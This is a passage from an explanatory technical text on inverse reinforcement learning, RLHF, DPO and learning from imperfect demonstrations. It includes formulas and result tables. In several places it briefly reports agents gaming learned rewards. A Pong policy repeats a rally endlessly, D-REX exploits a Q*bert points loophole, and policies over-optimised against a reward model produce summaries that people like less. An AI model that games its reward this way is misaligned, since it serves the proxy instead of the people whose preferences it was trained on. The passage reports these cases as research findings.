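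Matching an expert's totals also means matching a bad expert's performance. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by treating the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture $\psi$, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

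Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's list of totals. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Suppose an expert scores 0.5 for safety and 0.5 for speed, and an available policy scores 0.7 and 0.6. That policy beats the expert by at least 0.1 under any permitted weights, so the learner can choose it without knowing which feature matters more.

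The algorithm trains a policy for the current feature weights, shifts weight towards the features where that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The improvement over the expert comes from the designer's knowledge of which features are good, not from the demonstrations. The algorithm also works without demonstrations, by looking for the policy with the best worst-case reward.

### Imperfect demonstrators and learned critics

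Real demonstrators are neither optimal nor consistent. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that they produce better outputs more often:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y'))}.$$

This is the optimal RLHF policy from earlier, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives every output the same probability. The learner picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w\cdot\phi$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

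$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\phi],$$

where $\pi_w$ is the policy that the current weights imply. Training raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's own outputs. It stops when the two averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again.

Inferring a reward can improve on copying only if the reward is restricted. If $r$ can be any function, the best fit sets it to the logarithm of the demonstrators' frequencies, and the resulting policy is the one SFT would find. In the beach example, with summaries A, B and C written in the proportions 70, 20 and 10, this method would score A above C by $\log 7$, or 1.95, although C was the best summary. A reward with only a few features must fit thousands of posts with the same few weights, so it cannot reproduce every habit of the people who wrote them.

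IRL can also be slow. As *Model-free imitation learning with policy optimization* (2016) explains, most IRL algorithms run reinforcement learning afresh for each candidate reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in the same year, instead alternates between training a policy and training a classifier $D$. The classifier estimates the probability that an output came from the demonstrator, and the policy learns to make this estimate higher. For an ideal classifier,

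$$\log\frac{D(y\mid x)}{1-D(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

If the policy uses this quantity as its reward, it is rewarded for outputs that the demonstrator produces more often than it does. Once the policy's output distribution matches the demonstrator's, the ideal classifier assigns 0.5 to every output, so the reward is zero everywhere. GAIL can therefore produce a good policy without ending up with a reward that describes the demonstrator's goal.

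### Many correct answers, one demonstration

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited class $\Pi$. For a mathematics problem, the class must describe how particular people write solutions, including their choice of method, wording and punctuation. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, instead make an assumption about the task, which is only that the rule separating correct answers from incorrect ones belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$. The demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. In their basic setting, a question may have a huge number of correct answers. The learner sees $m$ questions with one correct answer to each, and must then give a correct answer to new questions.

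When demonstrations are always correct, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small demonstrator class. Each demonstrator's policy defines a reward rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, so any class of demonstrators yields a class of rules that is no larger. However, even a single rule can fit infinitely many demonstrators. If it accepts two answers to every question, a demonstrator might give the first answer half the time, always, or only on some questions. In the extreme case where every answer is correct, a learner who knows this can succeed without any demonstrations. But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to guarantee an accurate copy of a particular demonstrator's choices.

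Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can fail under this weaker assumption. In one of the paper's constructions, with numbers filled in, a single question has 200 possible answers. Rule 1 accepts answer $y^*$ and 99 others. Rule 2 accepts $y^*$ and the remaining 100. Rule 2 is the true one, and the demonstrator always answers $y^*$.

To apply maximum likelihood, the learner needs a policy for each rule, and a natural choice is to pick uniformly from the answers the rule accepts. The policy for rule 1 then gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/100, and the policy for rule 2 gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore wrongly selects rule 1, and the advantage of rule 1 grows with more data. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood is about 21,000 times as high under rule 1 as under rule 2. The selected policy is right only 1% of the time, even though every demonstration showed an answer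 that is correct under both rules.

This failure depends on which policies are allowed. A language model could learn to write $y^*$ every time, and SFT would then succeed. Joshi and colleagues therefore give another construction, which allows every policy whose answers are all correct under at least one of two rules. One rule accepts only the answer 0, the other accepts 0 or 1, and the demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others has the highest possible likelihood, although it may be wrong on almost every new question. A policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network would probably learn that policy from such data. The constructions show that high likelihood does not guarantee correct answers, but not that SFT usually fails.

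Joshi and colleagues' own learner keeps a weight for every rule in $\mathcal{R}$, starting at 1. For each training question, it does the following:

1. Choose the answer that has the greatest total weight of rules accepting it.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of each surviving rule that rejects the learner's own answer, and leave the other weights alone.

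The doubling is surprising because the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. But the total weight cannot rise. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the weight removed in step 2 is at least as large as the weight added in step 3. Correct demonstrations never eliminate the true rule, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$. Therefore

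$$M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million candidate rules, the weighted learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. A plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rules. In the 200-answer example, both rules accept $y^*$, so the weighted learner answers correctly from the start.

To answer new questions, the learner uses its weights from a randomly chosen point in training. Its expected error rate is of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$ and does not depend on how many correct answers each question has. When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner can still approach the demonstrator's score, but its shortfall may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Syed and Schapire's method, adapted to this setting, already gives the slower rate.

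The learner hedges across all the rules that remain possible and never decides which one is true, so this is not IRL in the strict sense. If each rule is a neural network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits, $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most $32N$, but a direct implementation would have to store a weight for each rule, which could mean up to $2^{32N}$ weights. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem. They prove that demonstrations can contain enough information to answer well even when they cannot support an accurate copy, but they do not provide a replacement for SFT.

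### Allowing more than one answer

Imperfect demonstrators pose less difficulty if the learner may give several answers and only the best one counts. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, compare the best of the learner's $k$ answers with a single answer from the demonstrator. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the learner's shortfall in score within $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the learner gives one answer, but grows only as $1/\varepsilon$ when it gives two or more, however poor the demonstrator is.

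Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the demonstrator chooses correctly 52% of the time. A learner that guesses scores 50%. To get within one percentage point of the demonstrator, it has to work out which answer the demonstrator favours, and detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that can give two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can include the correct one every time by offering both, which Chakraborty and Ma describe as a change from estimation to coverage.

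Offering more answers also reduces the part of the requirement due to the number of candidate rewards from $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\log k$. But this reduction can disappear if a single policy must do well under every reward in the class at once. A user benefits from either reduction only if a person or verifier can pick out the best answer.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

These guarantees concern doing as well as the demonstrator. Finding out what the demonstrator wants is harder, because many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any demonstrations because it makes all behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and suggests choosing the reward that favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the algorithm a definite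 answer, but that reward may not be the demonstrator's real one.

Some rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, and Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and others have characterised which ones. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to place P or place Q with equal probability. A driver who values each place at 1 and a driver who values P at 2 and Q at 0 expect the same reward, so they behave alike. If roadworks then make P the outcome 90% of the time, the manoeuvre is still worth 1 to the first driver but is worth 1.8 to the second. A policy trained on the wrong reward would match the driver under the old conditions but might not under the new ones. This weakens the claim that a goal transfers better than a policy, because the demonstrations may not determine the part of the goal that matters in the new setting.

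The ambiguity is worse when demonstrators make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. The same behaviour could come from someone who perfectly maximises a reward $r$, someone who perfectly minimises $-r$, or someone with no goals whose planner just lists the actions. They showed that preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity, because these explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour.

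The beach post shows why this matters for text. Its author may have called himself "terrified" for dramatic effect or exaggerated by accident. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people value the outputs they produce more often, so it treats a common mistake as something they want. This does little damage if the aim is only to match the posters, but training a policy to maximise the inferred reward could make the mistake more frequent.

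### Inferring rewards for language models

The IRL methods above require knowing what happens after each action, which is trivial for a language model because each new token is just added to the text so far. A developer can therefore generate as many practice outputs as needed without involving annotators. The argument from simplicity is harder to apply here. The classical case for IRL relies on the reward being simpler than the policy, but Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy.

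Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, applied IRL to demonstrations without preference labels. They first describe SFT as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises the policy for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrator writes. A policy that cannot match the demonstrator exactly therefore tends to spread its probability over all the demonstrated kinds of answer. Minimising the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$, penalises the policy for writing things the demonstrator would not, so the policy tends to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer. But this requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which are unknown. A GAIL-style classifier can substitute for them, though training it alongside the policy is unstable and takes a lot of compute.

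Sun and van der Schaar instead trained a classifier once and used its score as a reward model. Their good examples were outputs from the model after SFT, and their bad examples were outputs from the same model before SFT. They avoided comparing demonstrations with the model's own outputs because, when a stronger model or a person has written the demonstrations, a classifier can separate the two groups by word choice or format, which have little to do with quality.

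By the formula for GAIL, an ideal classifier trained on these two groups would give each output the score

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before SFT. This is DPO's implicit reward with $\beta=1$. The score is high for outputs that SFT made more likely, so selecting by it pushes the model further in the direction SFT had already moved it. Whether that helps depends on whether SFT mostly improved quality or mostly changed style.

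The tests used prompts from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and helpfulness, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. The models were GPT-2 for harmlessness and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar sampled several answers from the SFT model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked GPT-4 to compare it with the alternatives. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that their method won and lost; the rest were ties.

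| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer from the SFT model | 68% won, 18% lost | 93% won, 3% lost |
| The best of several answers, according to a reward model trained on human preferences | 42% won, 23% lost | 32% won, 38% lost |

Demonstrations alone thus produced a reward model roughly as useful as one trained on preferences. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The comparison with plain SFT was also uneven, because one method got several attempts and the other only one. Both language models were small even by 2024 standards.

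In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues turned an IRL method into an extra term in the SFT loss. This term links the model's values at neighbouring tokens so that training takes account of whole sequences. The method can run on a fixed set of demonstrations, without generating new text. They found that it kept the model's outputs more varied than SFT did while performing at least as well on the tasks.

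### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

Another way to get more from demonstrations is to treat each one as the winner of a comparison, as Shaikh and colleagues did. In 2024, Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which does this in rounds. In each round, the current model answers the demonstrators' prompts, and a DPO-style loss then trains it to rank each demonstration above its own answer. The improved model becomes the reference model and the source of rejected answers for the next round. The process has nothing left to correct once the model's outputs match the demonstrators' distribution, which also minimizes the SFT loss.

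Chen and colleagues reported better results than with SFT alone, which might suggest that the comparisons contain something the demonstrations lack. Swamy and colleagues proved that they need not. Their theorem concerns a variant of SPIN that replaces the logistic loss with a linear one and draws the rejected answers from the model as it currently stands. Its gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term that lowers the log-probability of the model's own answers. On average, this extra term is zero:

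$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\,1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so pushing down each output in proportion to how often the model writes it has no overall effect. The rejected answers therefore add only random variation, and the expected update is the same as in SFT for any kind of model.

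The original SPIN uses the logistic loss, so the theorem does not fully cover it. At the start of each round, though, all pairs have equal weight, as in DPO, so the first expected step is a scaled-down SFT step. Later steps differ because the weights change and the rejected answers come from an older version of the model, which may explain the reported gains. But the labels depend on the same assumption as Shaikh and colleagues' pairs, since nobody has judged the model's answers.

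## What can comparisons teach that demonstrations cannot?

Comparisons can add information that demonstrations lack, because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. For example, most people can tell a clean backflip from a failed one, though few can do a backflip themselves and nobody can do one with a one-legged robot's body.

### Recognising a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot that is little more than a jointed leg. They had no demonstrations for it to copy, and it was unclear what reward formula would produce the movement. Instead, they watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

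Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy practised in the simulator, learning to maximise the current estimate of the reward.
2. A program selected pairs of clips from this practice, favouring pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and a person chose between them.
3. The reward models trained on all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. A clip's reward was the sum of the rewards for its steps.

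The researchers also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert, the policy never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

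People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Even without human error, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than one trained on scores, probably because the scores varied widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training for the game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal from those early clips. The policy then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

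### Better summaries than the demonstrators wrote

Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would score 50%, so only the model trained on comparisons outperformed the people who wrote the demonstrations.

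Part of the gain came from the comparison-trained models writing longer summaries. For models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger comparison-trained model's summaries to the posters' summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model was also more biased towards longer summaries than people were. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

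The experiment does not show that comparisons beat demonstrations of equal cost. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. They had to train their SFT model on what Reddit users had already written.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to general requests. This produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling for OpenAI, and the training had three stages:

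1. SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
2. Training a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat the model trained only on demonstrations in about 73% of comparisons. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

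SFT alone had already improved on GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, so the demonstrations accounted for part of the progress. InstructGPT also had more data and more training than the SFT model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using comparisons. However, the SFT models stopped getting better at predicting the contractors' words in unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, yet people preferred the models that had trained for longer. This suggests that copying the demonstrations was the wrong target.

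### How ranked demonstrations help a learner pass its demonstrator

People can also compare demonstrations with each other. Suppose a person shows a robot how to run at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. A robot that matches the average demonstration will run at 2. If the person also says that the faster runs were better, the robot can infer that speed is good and try to run faster than 3.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called T-REX. T-REX fits a reward function to ranked demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry model, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Any strict ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any set of unranked demonstrations. To get enough training data from a dozen demonstrations, T-REX compares thousands of short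 excerpts and assumes that an excerpt from a higher-ranked demonstration is better. This assumption is often wrong for a single pair but useful on average.

T-REX learned each of eight Atari games from 12 demonstrations by a partly trained program, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table compares T-REX with a form of behaviour cloning that also saw only the screen, not the player's actions.

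| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

The learned reward did not always represent the game well. In Pong it gave more reward for long games than for winning. In Q\*bert it predicted scores poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which the demonstrations did not show. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a more complex game. When paid online workers ranked the demonstrations instead, they ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

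Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for human ranking. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then runs it with random actions mixed in at several rates. It assumes that more randomness means worse performance, ranks the runs accordingly and uses them as input to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, failing only in Pong. It beat the best demonstration by 77% and 418% on the two robot tasks. In Q\*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

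D-REX labels its runs without anyone judging them, by assuming that random actions make things worse. This assumption adds information to the demonstrations. If collisions become more frequent as randomness increases, the learner can infer that collisions are bad. A feature that is equally common at every level of randomness probably doesn't matter.

Brown and colleagues also analysed why rankings reduce the ambiguity of inferred rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. A random comparison halves the remaining possible weights on average, so about seven eliminate 99% of them. This is an ideal case, because real comparisons are not random in this sense and overlap much more in the weights they rule out.

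### Learning from answers worse than one's own

T-REX learned from poor demonstrations, but it trained its policy from scratch. Language-model developers usually start with a capable model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can learn from a pair of answers when both are worse than its own.

They started with a public collection of model-written answers and removed those from any model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained Llama models on the rest using either SFT, which used only the preferred answer in each pair, or DPO, which used both. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks.

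| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made the models much worse by pulling them towards the weak preferred answers, whereas DPO used the same preferred answers and made them slightly better.

In a simpler experiment that isolated the cause, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings and trained the 3B model on answers with a fixed number of these headings.

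| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

After DPO training, a model that normally wrote about six headings wrote 81, although no training answer had more than three. Reversing which answer was preferred in each pair had the opposite effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The increase therefore came from the difference within each pair, not from a general effect of DPO.

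The same approach worked on a full post-training recipe. Geng and colleagues took the *Tulu 3* project's 8-billion-parameter model after its SFT stage and trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without checking which answer in each pair was better. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the project's own preference data, which drew on much larger models and used GPT-4o as the judge, had raised it to 63.0.

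The Qwen result is a less strict test than it seems, because the larger Qwen model was weaker than the student only on average. It scored 63.1 on a competition mathematics benchmark where the student scored 31.2, so its answers there may well have been worth copying. A pair of Llama models gives cleaner evidence. They scored 75.7 and 44.4 on school mathematics problems, both below the student's 76.0, yet training on their answers raised the student's score to 81.5.

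Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results also improved as the average quality gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further brought little benefit. But SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and its results kept improving as that model got stronger.

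### A direction without a stopping point

The model that learned to write 81 headings turned nearly every word into a heading. Its training pairs showed that three headings were better than two, but not whether ten were better than six. A comparison shows which direction is better but not how far to go, whereas an SFT example shows a whole answer with a definite number of headings.

In principle, a large set of comparisons can show how far to move in a preferred direction, because the reward gap between two answers can be estimated from how often people choose each one. But if the labels always favour more headings, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and DPO can keep reducing its loss by moving further from the reference model. A higher $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner but doesn't set a limit. Comparisons on both sides of the ideal number of headings would set one, for example if they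 included a labeller choosing an answer with 8 headings over one with 80.

A reward model has the same weakness outside the range of its data. As Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder against an early reward model, the summaries improved and then got worse. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The robot that learned to run faster could fail the same way, because the three ranked runs are also consistent with an owner who thinks 3.5 metres per second is ideal and 5 is dangerous.

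Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis that shows why stopping matters. The student and two teachers are simple classifiers, each represented by a direction in a space with many dimensions. The closer a classifier's direction is to the true one, $\theta^*$, the more accurate it is. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

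where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Since $\theta_c$ is closer to the truth, $v$ points partly towards $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in many dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors, so a short move along $v$ does more good than harm.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. Stopping training at the best point would then improve the student by only about 0.1 percentage points. With unlimited training, the student would point along $v$ itself, and its accuracy would fall to about 55%. The theorem proves that weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but not that the improvement will be large. The gains in the language-model experiments were much bigger, so this simple model explains the direction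 of the effect better than its size.

### How much does a comparison add to the outputs?

Preference data include the outputs being compared, and a learner could learn from those without the labels. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) measures how much the labels add. The learner sees $n$ pairs of samples from an unknown distribution and estimates its parameters. In the paper's main examples, the preferred sample is the one with the higher probability under the true distribution.

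Suppose a learner wants to estimate the unknown mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and a judge prefers whichever of two samples is closer to that mean. If the samples are 0.2 and 1.0 and the judge picks 0.2, the mean must lie below their midpoint, 0.6. Each pair gives a limit like this, so the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest one above it. With $n$ pairs, this interval shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the error from averaging the samples shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 pairs, the average would typically be off by about 0.007, while the interval would be about 0.0004 wide.

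This advantage requires a judge who never makes mistakes. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model instead, the error goes back to shrinking as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the labels only reduce it by a constant factor. In statistical terms, a pair of samples from this distribution carries 2 units of information about the mean. Jourdan and colleagues' formula for what a noisy label adds is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(-\ell)\,(x-y)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac14\cdot 2 = \tfrac12,$$

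where $x$ and $y$ are the samples and $\ell$ is the difference in their log-probabilities. The label therefore adds at most a quarter of what the learner already had, which reduces the error by at most 11%.

Human labels are closer to the noisy case. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, almost the same rate as the researchers in the summary project. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory therefore does not explain the large gains from human preferences. In their examples, a better output is also a more typical one, so the labels help the learner learn what the demonstrators usually do. For the beach post, the best summary was the one that posters wrote least often, so preferences are valuable there because they depart from the demonstrators' habits. The theory's examples exclude such cases.

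Even with a perfect judge, labeling samples one at a time is sometimes a better use of the judge's time than comparing pairs. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) studies labels that mark a sample as good or bad depending on whether its probability density passes a known threshold. These labels can also make the error shrink roughly as $1/n$, and they sometimes work where comparisons are useless.

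The exponential distribution, often used for waiting times, is an example. Shorter waits always have a higher density, whatever the average wait is, so a judge comparing two waits will always prefer the shorter one, and the learner finds out nothing about the average. But the longest wait that still counts as good depends on the average, so good-or-bad labels are informative. Jourdan and Flammarion also give a case in which comparisons are more informative, so neither kind of label is better for every problem.

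### Answers that nobody judged

A comparison covers only two of the enormous number of outputs a language model can produce. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequence using a model with three possible answers and a single comparison, in which the first answer beat the second.

| | First answer (preferred) | Second answer (rejected) | Third answer (never judged) |
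|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The policy with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss depends only on how the first two probabilities have changed relative to each other. Once the second reaches zero, the loss is zero, no matter how the remaining probability is divided. The policy in the middle row therefore has zero loss, yet it gives the preferred answer less often than before and usually gives an answer that nobody has looked at. DPO could recover the optimal policy in the earlier three-summary example because comparisons connected all three summaries.

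Probabilities move this way in real training too. Yin and colleagues trained small coding models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tracked the probability of several kinds of answer. SFT made the preferred answers more likely. DPO made every kind they tracked less likely, including the preferred answers, although the probability of rejected answers fell most. The lost probability went to whatever output was already most likely. Running SFT before DPO did not prevent the drop.

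The loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and of the rejected answer by 3. The gap between their implicit rewards grows from 0 to 2, so the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the preferred answer is now only about a third as likely as before. One plausible cause is that the two answers often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

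When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely, the effect depends on where the probability goes. A shift towards the model's favourite output helps if that output is better than both answers in the pair, and does harm if it is worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that this harm explains their two failures, in which they trained the 8B model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Both answers in each pair were far better than the 8B model's own, but both became less likely during training, and the model got worse. The researchers link these falls to similar ones that Noam Razin and colleagues reported in 2024.

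One remedy is to include the SFT loss. Yin and colleagues minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's average probability per token for the preferred answer (a geometric mean). While the model finds that answer unlikely, the SFT term dominates and raises its probability. As the answer becomes more likely, the DPO term takes over. In their tests, this made preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

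The SFT term treats the preferred answer as a demonstration, so the absolute quality of that answer matters again. On weak data like that in the delta learning experiments, the term would probably pull a strong model towards answers worse than its own. Training can avoid this problem by collecting new comparisons that include the answers the policy now favours, as Christiano and colleagues did with Hopper. But this requires a judge who is available throughout training and is not fooled by persuasive wrong answers.

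## Why can a separate reward model beat direct training on preferences?

A reward model can serve as that judge throughout training and takes little compute to run, but it learns only from the original comparisons. Training through a reward model often produces a better policy than DPO, which learns from the preferences directly. Swamy and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because DPO should do at least as well. Fitting a reward model to preferences can lose information about what people want but cannot add any, and sampling new outputs from the policy adds none either, because no person judges them.

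### When both routes lead to the same policy

Under idealised conditions, Swamy and colleagues proved, the two methods find the same policy. The simplest version has no reference model, and the policy instead earns a bonus for keeping its outputs varied. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, one for each available policy. Fitting one to the preferences gives $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy under which the preferences are most likely. Reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ then finds

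$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\hat r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\hat r(x,y'))} = \hat\pi(y\mid x),$$

because the probabilities in $\hat\pi$ already sum to one. The detour through a reward model ends at the policy that direct training would have found in one step.

With a reference model, the same argument leads to DPO's solution if the policy class contains the best policy overall. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible outputs. But it requires training to find the exact optimum each time, and the reward models and policies to express the same set of rewards.

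That last condition often doesn't hold. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method performs better with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

| | A reward model can express the true reward | No reward model can |
|---|---|---|
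| The policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| It does not | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

The same pattern appeared with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. RLHF outperformed DPO when it had a perfect reward but half of the policy's layers were frozen. A version of DPO that received fresh labels on the policy's own outputs outperformed RLHF when only the last layers of the reward model were trained.

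### A gap under controlled conditions

Swamy and colleagues tried to match the theorem's conditions as closely as they could. They trained small open language models from the Pythia family on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons between summaries. Their reward model was the SFT model with one extra linear layer, and they trained it on the same comparisons as DPO.

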